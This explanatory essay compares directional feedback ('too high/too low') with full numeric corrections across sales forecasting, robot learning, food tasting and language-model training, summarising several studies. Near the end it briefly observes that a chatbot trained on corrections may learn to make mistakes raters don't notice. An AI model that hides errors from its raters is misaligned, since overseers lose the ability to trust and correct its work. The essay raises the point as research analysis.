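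Whether the votes helped depends on the measure of error. Moving the estimate from 500 to 400 lowers the mean absolute error from 180 to 160 but raises the mean squared error from 42,000 to 64,000. Moving it from 500 to 560 instead lowers the mean squared error to 38,400 but raises the mean absolute error to 192.

A form that asks before the week begins whether a forecast is too high or too low should specify whether to compare it with the middle outcome or the average. A manager who knows these odds could honestly call 500 too high or too low, depending on the comparison.

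The size of the step matters too. With steps of 10 units, the occasional good week keeps pushing the forecast back up, so it ends up averaging about 420. With steps of 1 unit, it averages about 402 but takes around 500 weeks to get there.

If the steps up and down are unequal, the forecast settles somewhere other than the median. For example, if head office raises the forecast by 30 units for "too low" and lowers it by 10 for "too high", the forecast settles where three-quarters of outcomes fall below it. That is the right stock level for the shop in the earlier example, which loses $6 on a missed sale and $2 on an unsold unit. Head office can therefore find a good stock level from directions alone, provided somebody has worked out the costs.

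### How much information the size adds

When sales vary symmetrically, the median and the mean are the same and votes lead to the right place. They just carry less information than numbers. Suppose many managers judge the same quantity, their judgments follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, and head office wants to know the centre of that distribution. Let *z* be the distance from the software's estimate to the true centre, in standard deviations. A direction then carries this share of the information in a full number:

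*φ*(*z*)² / [*Φ*(*z*) × (1 − *Φ*(*z*))]

*φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and *Φ*(*z*) is the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The top of the fraction reflects how quickly the share of "too low" votes changes as the centre moves, and the bottom is the random variation in a single vote. When the estimate is exactly at the centre, the formula gives 0.399² / (0.5 × 0.5), which is 2/π, or about 64%.

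| Distance from estimate to centre | Information in a direction | Votes worth 100 full numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 58% | 172 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 763 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

Votes give little information about a bad estimate because nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 99 managers out of 100 call a forecast too low, head office learns that it is far off but not how far. Moving the estimate and asking again solves this, because managers are then voting on an estimate closer to the middle of their opinions.

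If the spread of the judgments is known, the share of votes also gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose the managers' judgments have a standard deviation of 50 units and 69 out of 100 managers say that 500 is too low. In a normal distribution, 69% of judgments lie above a point half a standard deviation below the centre, so the centre is about 525. This figure has a standard error of about 6.6 units, compared with 5 if all 100 managers had given numbers.

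If head office doesn't know the spread, the same 69% could come from a centre of 525 with a standard deviation of 50, or a centre of 550 with a standard deviation of 100. Head office could tell these apart by asking half the managers about 500 and the other half about 540. About 38% of those asked about 540 would say "too low" if the centre were 525, and about 54% if it were 550.

One advantage of votes over numbers is that they limit the effect of a single mistake. A manager who types 5,000 instead of 500 raises the average of ten judgments by 450 units, but a mistaken vote counts no more than any other. Accidental votes in the wrong direction mostly slow the process. If one vote in ten is wrong at random, the 64% falls to 41%, but the "too high" and "too low" votes still balance at the same estimate.

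### One answer about one forecast

Most forecasts get only one answer, from one manager. Head office then needs a record of past weeks to estimate how large a correction "too low" usually requires.

In the earlier variance example, the private part of sales had a variance of 100, and the manager's judgment of it had an error with a standard deviation of 5. If these quantities are normally distributed, the best response is to add about 7 units when the manager says "too low" and subtract about 7 when the manager says "too high". The table compares this with more detailed answers. The comparison assumes that the manager chooses the best cutoffs between answers and that head office knows the best correction for each.

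| What the manager gives | Mean squared error, private error of 5 | Mean squared error, private error of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| A direct forecast | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| "Too high" or "too low" | 49.1 | 87.3 |
| The same, plus "about right" | 35.2 | 83.8 |
| Five answers, from "much too high" to "much too low" | 26.4 | 81.6 |
| A number of units | 20 | 80 |

An answer of "too high" or "too low" works better than a complete forecast when the manager has a good idea of what promotions do, because it leaves out her error about an ordinary week. When she judges promotions badly, the two work about equally well. In both cases, a choice of five answers recovers most of the benefit of a number, so a manager who dislikes stating a number can be offered more than two options.

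Besides adding detail, the "about right" option stops head office from changing good forecasts for no reason. Without it, a manager with nothing to report has to answer "too high" or "too low", and head office then moves a good forecast by 7 units.

### Corrective advice to robots

Robotics researchers have used directional feedback for years, because people can often see that a robot should turn further left without knowing by how many degrees. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method called COACH ("COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans") and extends it to robots that learn from camera images.

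A person watches the robot and gives a signal *h* for each part of its action. The signal is +1 for "increase", −1 for "decrease" and 0 for no advice. The designer chooses a fixed size *e* in advance, and the method treats

error = *h* × *e*

as the amount by which the action was wrong. In the original version, the robot's action in a situation is a weighted sum of features *f* that describe the situation, with weights *θ*. A second weighted sum, *H*, uses the same features with weights *ψ* to predict the person's advice. Each signal changes both sets of weights:

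change in *ψ* = *β* × (*h* − *H*) × *f*

change in *θ* = |*H*| × *h* × *e* × *f*

The learning rate *β* controls how quickly the prediction follows new advice. Because the change in *θ* is proportional to |*H*|, consistent advice produces larger steps. In a single situation with *f* = 1, *e* = 10, *β* = 0.5 and *H* starting at zero, three signals to increase raise *H* to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the action rises by 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If the person then signals a decrease, *H* drops to about −0.06 and the action falls by only 0.6. A change of direction suggests that the robot has just passed the right value, and the method then takes a smaller step. A series of directions can therefore supply part of the missing information about the size of the correction.

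The newer version, D-COACH, uses a neural network and replaces the prediction *H* with a memory of past corrections. It adds *h* × *e* to the robot's action, stores the result as the desired action and trains the network on such examples repeatedly. In a racing game and on small robots, a standard reinforcement learning method made no progress in the time people took to train D-COACH. But stored corrections can go out of date. If a person says "steer more" when the steering is at 0.2 and *e* is 0.1, the memory holds 0.3 as the desired value. Once the robot has learned to steer at 0.5, that example pulls it back toward 0.3. D-COACH limits this effect by discarding the oldest corrections when its memory is full.

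Even vaguer advice can work. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) gave one learning algorithm three kinds of feedback on a small car's routes through simulated homes. The teacher supplied the best of 64 short paths, a preference between two paths, or rough advice such as "avoid doors". In the home where the teacher wanted the car to avoid doors, it learned to do so from each kind of feedback. Their mathematical guarantee requires only that following the feedback takes the robot some fraction of the way to the best action, and the guarantee weakens in proportion as that fraction shrinks. But the teachers were computer programs, so the experiment can't show which kind of feedback people give most reliably.

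### Directions against sizes

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, compared human corrections that give only a direction with ones that also give a size. Their robot plans each movement to minimise a weighted sum of features such as joint angles and effort, but the weights the person would want are unknown. While the robot moves, the person presses a key to push it in some direction, and each push narrows down the possible weights.

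A simple version of the method is a number-guessing game. If the right value lies between 0 and 1,000 and the robot guesses 500, "too low" rules out everything below 500, and the next guess is 750. Ten answers narrow the range to about one unit. When the robot has several weights to estimate, each push rules out one side of a flat boundary through the current guess, and the robot makes its next guess near the centre of what remains. With five weights, each push removes at least a fifth of the remaining volume.

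This is much faster than moving by small steps, but a wrong answer permanently rules out the right value. The method also needs a single right value. In the earlier example, sales are 400 in most weeks, but one good week would produce a "too low" vote at 500 and rule out 400. Jin and colleagues allow for inconsistent people by averaging several corrections before each cut, so only the average has to be in the right direction.

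They argue that a valid size is harder to give than a valid direction. A correction that includes a size must leave the robot's movement better than before, so the room for error shrinks as the movement gets closer to the right one. Half of all possible directions are improvements, however close the movement already is.

Seventeen volunteers, all new to the task, tested this in two computer games. In one they guided a robot arm around an obstacle, and in the other a drone through a gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with each method, in varied order, without knowing which method was in use.

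| | Directions | Sized corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds, robot arm | 97.65% | 80% |
| Successful rounds, drone | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, robot arm | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Corrections per successful round, drone | 3.27 | 12.20 |

The study can't show that leaving out the size caused the improvement, because the two methods also learned from corrections differently. The version that used size shifted the weights by small amounts instead of cutting away possibilities. Also, players never stated a size, so the computer inferred it from how long they held down a key, which may have had little to do with how far they wanted the robot to move.

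A simulation in the same paper suggests that the learning rule accounts for some of the difference. Every simulated correction within a run had the same size, so the sizes carried no useful information, yet the directional method still learned in fewer corrections. The sized method learned slowly with small corrections and became unstable near the goal with slightly larger ones. A fairer comparison would give both groups a clear way to state a size, then use the same learning rule with and without the sizes.

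### Corrections that show where to adjust

More recent robot studies use people's corrections, but not as targets for the robot to copy. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method called Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC) on a humanoid robot. The robot had already learned three tasks from demonstrations but often failed in the last few centimetres. A person watched 8 to 10 attempts at each task and nudged the arm with a hand controller when it was about to go wrong.

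ARC leaves the original controller unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. It learns when a correction is likely to be needed from the moments just before each nudge, and which combinations of joint movements people use from the nudges themselves. The arm has seven joints, but two or three combinations accounted for at least 96% of the corrections, measured by squared size. The robot then practises on its own within those limits and learns from success and failure how far to move.

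The comparison method copied the people's corrections, including their sizes, and used the same rule for when to act. Each method had 12 attempts at each task.

| Task | Original controller | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Putting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying the corrections succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, no better than the 12 successes without any correction, while ARC succeeded in 27. But ARC had practised with a reward for success, which the copying method did not get. ARC could also move the joints only in the two or three chosen combinations, while the copying method could move all seven freely.

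Singh and colleagues removed this last difference in a follow-up test. They trained another copying model, restricted it to the same combinations and limits as ARC, and compared the two on 2,499 moments when a correction was due. For the joint that moved most, the copying model's median correction was 0.52°, 3.7 times ARC's 0.14°. On the main combination, the two moved in the same direction in only 38% of the moments when the corrections were more than trivial.

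So the restriction alone doesn't explain why the methods behaved differently. However, the researchers report no success rate for the restricted copying model, so it might have done better than the unrestricted one. It had also learned little about how people make corrections. On corrections it hadn't seen, its average error was 1.90°, compared with 1.98° for a model that always predicted no correction and 1.23° for the best possible answer within the restriction. With so few examples to learn from, copying might fail even if the sizes of people's corrections were right.

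ARC doesn't test "too high" or "too low" either. The typical size of people's corrections limits the size of ARC's own. During practice, the robot tries each combination in both directions, so success and failure determine the direction of a correction as well as its size. In forecasting terms, people's main contribution was closer to pointing out the weeks and products that need attention than to voting on a forecast.

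Sizes may still be worth keeping where people agree on them. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, train a model to predict both the average human correction and how much corrections vary, separately for each part of a movement. They then penalise the robot for departing from the average by

(departure from the average correction)² / (variance of the corrections)

Suppose people raise a gripper by 9 to 11 mm but move it sideways by −10 to +10 mm. With standard deviations of 1 and 10 mm, the penalty for a 2 mm departure from the average correction is 4 vertically and 0.04 sideways. The robot therefore stays close to the height people chose, while its own estimate largely sets the sideways position. Over three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts. A method that used corrections without this distinction succeeded in 57.5%, and one without corrections in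 42.1%, though the methods also differed in other ways.

A correction can also serve as a comparison that ranks the person's movement above the one the robot had planned. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train on such pairs in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, much as developers train chatbots on preferences between answers. With one type of robot controller, their method had an average success rate of 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for an established method that adds corrections to the training examples. But their operators could step in before a mistake because a headset showed them the robot's planned movement, and this earlier timing may explain part of the gain.

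### "Just about right"

Food companies routinely ask people in which direction a product is off. On a *just-about-right scale*, a taster says whether a drink is much too sweet, somewhat too sweet, just about right, somewhat too weak in sweetness or much too weak. Alternatively, tasters can rate how much they like each of several versions, and the company can make the one they like most. Because a liking score is a whole judgment and "too sweet" is only a direction, comparing the two methods is a direct test of whether directions lead to the version people like most.

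Popper and Kroll, in *Goldilocks would approve*, describe a 1998 experiment by Epler, Chambers and Kemp with five lemonades that differed only in sugar. Some tasters used a just-about-right scale and others rated their liking. The best sugar level was about 9.5% according to the just-about-right scale and about 10.5% according to the liking ratings. When a separate group tasted both versions, they preferred the sweeter one. In another study of a fruit drink, the just-about-right scale led to 20% less sweetener than the liking ratings.

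*Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* (2015) reached a similar result with coffee-flavoured milk. In the study, 388 people each tasted four of 20 recipes. The recipe that came closest to people's stated ideals had more coffee and less milk and sugar than the one they liked most. In a direct comparison, tasters significantly preferred the weaker, milkier and sweeter drink. The paper concludes that people sincerely believe they want dark, rich coffee when they don't.

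More detail about size wouldn't have solved this problem. The coffee researchers measured how far each drink was from the ideal as well as the direction, and the recipe still came out wrong. The problem is the ideal that people compare the drink with. Epler and colleagues suggested that tasters call a drink too sweet because they think sugar is unhealthy, even while enjoying it. Popper and Kroll know of only one study that tested this. It compared people who were more and less concerned about healthy eating, and its results were inconclusive. They expect similar biases elsewhere, with many people saying that a biscuit has too few chocolate chips whatever the recipe, and that coffee is too bitter even though some bitterness makes them like it more.

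The lemonade result could also arise without any bias. Suppose people's ideal sugar levels are normally distributed around 9.5% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and liking falls twice as much per point when a drink isn't sweet enough as when it is too sweet. Average liking peaks at about 10.5%, where two-thirds of people's ideals lie below the recipe. Balancing the "too sweet" and "not sweet enough" votes would still lead to 9.5%, because a mild complaint counts as much as a serious one.

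Popper and Kroll also warn against using the number of complaints to judge how big a change should be. If more people want extra citrus flavour than extra sweetness, the drink doesn't necessarily need a bigger change in citrus, because a small change in one ingredient may be as noticeable as a large change in another. Any change could also put off the people who thought the drink was just right.

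Even asking whether something is too high or too low can affect people's other answers. In a study of four dairy desserts, people who filled in just-about-right scales gave different overall liking scores from people who rated only their liking. Asking how sweet or thick the desserts were, without mentioning an ideal, didn't have this effect. A company that wants both just-about-right ratings and liking scores would do better to get them from separate groups.

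Directions remain popular because a company can ask whether its only prototype is too sweet, whereas finding the best recipe from liking scores takes several versions, such as the five lemonades or 20 coffee milks. The company could use directions to choose the next recipe and then have new tasters compare that recipe with a slightly sweeter and a slightly less sweet one. If it had settled on 9.5% sugar, it would then have a good chance of finding that people preferred 10.5%.

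## Would this work for training language models?

A chatbot's answer is text rather than a number of units like a sales residual, so a developer who wants corrections must first decide what people should correct. People could change the score an AI judge gave the answer, edit the answer, or write down what is wrong or missing.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to delete inactive accounts from a database. The chatbot suggests `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account because it lacks `WHERE status = 'inactive'`. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this error as an example of a crucial omission. The explanation around the command is clear and polite, and an AI judge gives the answer 7 out of 10. A rater could say "five points too high", add the missing words, or write "this deletes everyone, not just inactive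 users".

### Correcting the score

"Five points too high" is a residual of −5, which lowers the judge's score from 7 to 2. A developer can train a model on many such corrections to predict the correction for each new answer, then add that prediction to the judge's score.

In training, only the differences between answers' scores matter. Suppose the judge gave 6 to a clumsier answer with the right command. The judge's scores would train the chatbot towards the dangerous answer, while the corrected scores of 2 and 6 would train it towards the safe one. Common training methods compare each answer's score with the average for the same question, so nothing would change if the rater took five points off both. A rater who is equally harsh on every answer therefore does little damage.

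A corrected score doesn't show what was wrong. A dangerous command and a rude tone could both get −5, and the developer would need many examples to teach a model the difference. The rater also has to guess how much a point represents on the judge's scale.

Robotics researchers already use rewards with a learned correction. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a fixed reward, such as a designer's best guess or code written by a language model, and use

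total reward = fixed reward + learned correction

A teacher, usually a computer program, picks the better of two short clips of robot behaviour, and the correction is adjusted until the total reward agrees with those choices, so nobody states the correction directly. *CoRe* (2026) also combines a written reward with a correction learned from preferences. Human-Residual Steering, described earlier, also learns its corrections from ordinary ratings.

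The database example shows how a preference can teach a correction. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers the dangerous answer is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is its score minus the safe answer's score. With scores of 7 and 6, that is 73%. If the rater prefers the safe answer, training pushes the gap down in proportion to 0.73. If she prefers the dangerous one, as the judge predicted, training pushes it up in proportion to only 0.27, so labels that contradict the judge have more effect. But a single preference shows only that the dangerous answer should lose more than one point relative to the safe one, not that it should lose five.

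Cao and colleagues first learned a reward from demonstrations in a simulated task where a robot presses a button. When they retrained that reward on preferences, the robot's success rate stalled at 20%, but it reached 100% when they kept the reward fixed and added a learned correction. The corrected rewards also did better than rewards learned from the same number of preferences alone. At least in robotics, then, a developer can apparently benefit from learning a residual without asking anyone to state one.

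### Editing the answer

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on a user's edits. The developer can train the model to produce the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original, or to minimise the number of changes the user makes. In the terms used for forecasts, the first treats the edit as a whole judgment, the second as a direction, and the third as a size.

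The size of an edit is the least trustworthy of the three. Adding `WHERE status = 'inactive'` changes about four words, or 4% of a 100-word answer, while rewriting half the answer in a friendlier tone changes 50%. By that measure, the change in tone matters about 12 times as much as the `WHERE` clause. Editors also start from the existing draft, so they can't easily show that the whole approach is wrong, and they have to know the right answer.

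Misra and colleagues tested the first two uses, separately and combined, on summaries and emails. The editor was a language model with a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "second person narrative". In one version it edited the text to meet every preference, and in the other only some of them. The table shows how much an editor that applied every preference still had to change the trained models' answers, relative to their length.

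| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Produce the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training the model to copy the edited summaries helped when the editor had fixed every fault, but barely helped when some remained. Training it only to prefer the edit to the original made it worse than no training in one case. Combining the two methods worked by far the best for summaries, but not for emails. The best way to use edits therefore depends on the task and on how thoroughly people edit. Real users may also give up on a bad answer and leave it unedited, and the data would then record it as perfect.

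Researchers have collected edits from people too. In *RLHF-V* (2023), annotators corrected the false parts of AI-written image descriptions, changing 2.65 segments per description on average. A corrected description differs from the original only where the annotator found a mistake. This makes the comparison easier to interpret than a preference between two separately written descriptions, which differ in many ways unrelated to accuracy. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), some annotators wrote feedback and others edited the answer to match it.

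### The closest comparison with preferences

The best direct comparison is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators read pairs of long answers from a small Llama model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons, and said which answer was better overall. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite became a training pair in which the later version counted as better.

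When people compared the resulting models' answers, the model trained on rewrites had an Elo score of 1634 (a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess), against 1465 for the one trained on overall preferences. That gap implies the model trained on rewrites would win about 73% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%. The full procedure took annotators 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for the preference alone.

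The rewrites supplied 1,303 training pairs and the preferences only 277, but training on a sample of 277 rewrites still gave a score of 1620, so the number of pairs explains little of the gap. Other differences are harder to rule out. The two models started from different points and were trained with different formulas. The language model also did the rewriting, so the result depends on its skill at revision as well as on the annotators' marks. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much each rewrite improves an answer, or whether every rewrite is an improvement.

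Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly ever marked the same passages for the same reasons. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports higher agreement on errors than on preferences, and both tasks took about six minutes. Its annotators looked for three defined kinds of error, including missing information. Asking "Is anything missing?" may therefore get more consistent answers than asking people to mark whatever they dislike.

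None of these studies isolates the effect of how the question is worded. To test that, an experimenter could show raters the same answers with the judge's scores, ask half for a new score and half for the points to add or subtract, and then train a model on each set in the same way.

### Criticising what is missing

A criticism is easier for the rater to write than an edit. She can write "this deletes everyone" without knowing the right command, but a person or a model then has to turn her complaint into a better answer. A criticism also leaves unclear how serious the problem is and what to do when complaints conflict.

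Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked language models to improve faulty answers with and without feedback. On 2,000 answers with planted errors and simulated feedback, the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the problems without feedback and 95.6% with it. On 1,000 real conversations with comments from users, its rate rose from 70% to 89%, and a smaller model's rose from 26% to 53%.

An AI judge then compared the two improved versions of each answer. For the larger model's answers, when only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 54.6% of the time in the planted-error cases and 34% of the time in the real conversations. The 34% figure is less certain because it relies on another AI assessment of which versions had fixed the problem, and that assessment agreed poorly with people's assessments of the real conversations. Still, a developer who used such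 a judge to test whether human feedback was worth paying for could easily conclude that it wasn't.

A further test suggests why. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers in which a planted error had been fixed in only one. It chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error by itself, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. A model that misses what an answer leaves out when revising it is also more likely to miss it when judging.

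Criticism can train AI judges as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied judges that critique two answers and then choose between them. When leading models chose the answer people preferred, their critique was still flawed in 20–30% of cases. Rewarding only the choice rewards those flawed critiques too, so the researchers added a bonus when the judge's main points matched a human critic's. This improved the judges' choices. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a second model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed.

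### Ratings that depend on the learner

Ordinary ratings may already be partly relative. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Each worker was told that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and watched it behave that way twice. On the third attempt, every dog took the same "alright" route, which was safe but slow. Workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

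For the first step of that third attempt, the average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. People praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and otherwise punished it.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

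If a chatbot's answers are usually worth 4 points, an answer worth 6 has an advantage of +2. Once its usual answers are worth 7, the same answer has an advantage of −1. The formula doesn't fit the dog experiment perfectly, since it predicts a rating near zero when an alright dog does what it did before, and people gave −18.3. But the experiment shows that ratings can depend on what the rater expected even when no estimate is mentioned.

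This matters when a developer pools ratings collected over several years. People may praise good behaviour less once they expect it, and a method that treats ratings as fixed scores can then lower its estimate of the behaviour even if the behaviour hasn't changed. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that could unlearn a behaviour this way. But nobody in the experiment rated text, and people who rate answers from many unnamed chatbots may not form such clear expectations.

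### Corrections that go out of date

A correction to a judge's score has the same weakness as "up by 100". It no longer applies once a new judge gives a different score, unless the developer saved the old score.

Replacing the chatbot is a bigger problem. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of an earlier version's answers, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, and the new version's answers become less like those as training proceeds. Once the chatbot stops leaving conditions out of database commands, corrections for that mistake are of little further use, and nobody has yet corrected its new mistakes.

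Developers therefore usually penalise the new version for moving too far from the old one, which keeps the feedback relevant but also limits how much the model can change. Wang and colleagues instead keep retraining the model that predicts their bonus while the judge learns. Full ratings of old answers also go out of date.

### How this differs from sales forecasting

Measuring how far planners overshoot requires sales records, and most chatbot answers have no equivalent. Code that a developer can run against tests is one exception. AISI assumes in its research agenda that outputs have a true quality that someone could know in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately.

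The model may also know more than the rater. AISI gives the example of code that human judges can't assess just by reading it. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including "expertise-limited verification", limited attention and disagreement about values.

Suppose a rater corrects 60% of bad answers and wrongly corrects 10% of good ones. If 700 out of 1,000 answers are good, she makes 180 justified corrections and 70 needless ones, so 72% of her corrections are right. If the model improves until 950 answers are good, she makes 30 justified corrections and 95 needless ones, so only 24% of her corrections are right. Her skill hasn't changed, but a developer who trains on her corrections would now mostly be teaching the model to make mistakes.

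Finally, forecasting software usually doesn't learn from whether planners approve of its forecasts, whereas a chatbot trained on corrections learns to avoid being corrected, either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that raters don't notice. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people caught far more of the typing mistakes than of the errors that broke a definition. Training a model with the same penalty for every correction would therefore put much more pressure on it to eliminate the typing mistakes. The flawed critiques that Wang and colleagues found behind correct choices are related evidence, because training on the choice alone rewards a judge that reaches the expected verdict for a bad reason, but they don't show a model learning to fool people.

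### When people and models make the same mistakes

People can correct a model only where their errors differ from its own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

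If a person and a model are equally accurate, have no steady bias and have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, then the best use of the difference between their forecasts removes this share of the model's mean squared error:

(1 − *ρ*)/2

At a correlation of 0.216 that is 39%, and at 0.963 it is less than 2%. Some of the overlap in errors is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. But because of the overlap, asking forecasters how far a model's number should move could still add very little, however carefully the question is worded.

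Byun and Wilder studied the opposite problem of whether a person who doesn't know how good an AI is can safely use its forecasts. They prove that using the AI to some extent is guaranteed to help if the AI has at least a known minimum of useful information and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be more informative or the person less accurate for this to hold. They also tried prompts that asked models to disagree with the obvious view, correct likely human errors or rely on different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

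### Language models as the adjusters

Language models can now do much of what the store manager does. They can read about promotions and holidays and adjust a statistical forecast to account for them. In Kwon, Jeong and Lee's *JudgeCast* (2026), a forecasting model predicts from past values alone. GPT-5 mini then labels each outside influence on a five-step scale from strongly downward to strongly upward, and turns the labels into a numerical adjustment.

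When the true value arrives, the system calculates the residual, generates four alternative sets of labels and checks which set would have produced the best adjustment. It saves that set for future reference if the adjustment would have improved the forecast. Across seven datasets, the adjustments reduced the forecasting model's mean squared error by 6% to 29%. The largest reduction was for daily shop sales with promotions, where the forecasting model's input didn't include the promotions, so the language model had information to add.

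Even an exact residual doesn't show which judgment was wrong. If sales beat the forecast during a promotion in rainy weather, the system may have underestimated the promotion or overestimated the effect of the rain. Kwon and colleagues say that the labels they save may not describe the true causes. The method also needs outcomes to learn from.

The travel company Trip.com has tested a similar system on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the Spring Festival holiday, the statistical forecast was off by 263% on average, and the language model's revision by 33%. The model had looked up what happened around the same festival the year before. It also recorded each change with its reason and kept the original forecast, which few of the human planners in the field studies did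 well. But this result covers only one holiday on one route, which is too little to tell how often such revisions go wrong.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, give a better idea of the failures. They tested language models on 1,320 simulated stock-ordering problems, some built from real clothing sales. In one setup, a standard formula recommended each order and the language model could override it. The score is profit divided by the maximum possible with perfect foresight and no leftover stock. With Gemini 3 Flash, the formula alone scored 0.445, the language model alone 0.494 and the two together 0.538.

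The language model was good at spotting shifts in demand, but it also treated random variation as shifts. When average demand was constant and deliveries were predictable, the formula scored 0.802 alone and 0.771 with the language model's overrides. The language model also responded only slightly to changes in costs. As missed sales became much more expensive relative to leftover stock, the share of periods in which it had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, compared with 47% to 60% for the formula. When delivery times were known, having the language model estimate demand and the formula set the order worked better, much as the car parts chain let people adjust the forecast but not the final decision.

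Baek and colleagues then gave 69 people in a classroom three of these problems each.

| Who decided the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's written guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the language model's reasons | 0.534 |

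People improved on the language model when they made the final decision, but not when they gave only occasional guidance. The participants entered complete orders, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking them for an adjustment would have worked better.

### What people can still add

Baek and colleagues found that people changed the language model's orders mainly after sudden jumps in demand, when the season was changing, and when a delivery had gone missing without the model detecting it. In these cases, people applied the same kinds of reasoning that the language model had added to the formula. People helped because they and the model missed different things, and that advantage could shrink as models improve. The model in the experiment is already well behind the best available now.

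People's advantage over a language model lasts longer when it comes from information nobody has written down, such as the rumour about the shop across the road. If the model can read the manager's email, she doesn't need to report a promotion mentioned there.

For chatbots, a model's estimate often leaves out what the user wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 48% of the critical comments in real conversations contained advice that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Many of the others were personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A better model might learn to ask about this first, but the answer still has to come from the user. Raters also still have to be asked when they have the authority to decide how a chatbot should behave, because predicting their decision perfectly doesn't amount to getting their consent.
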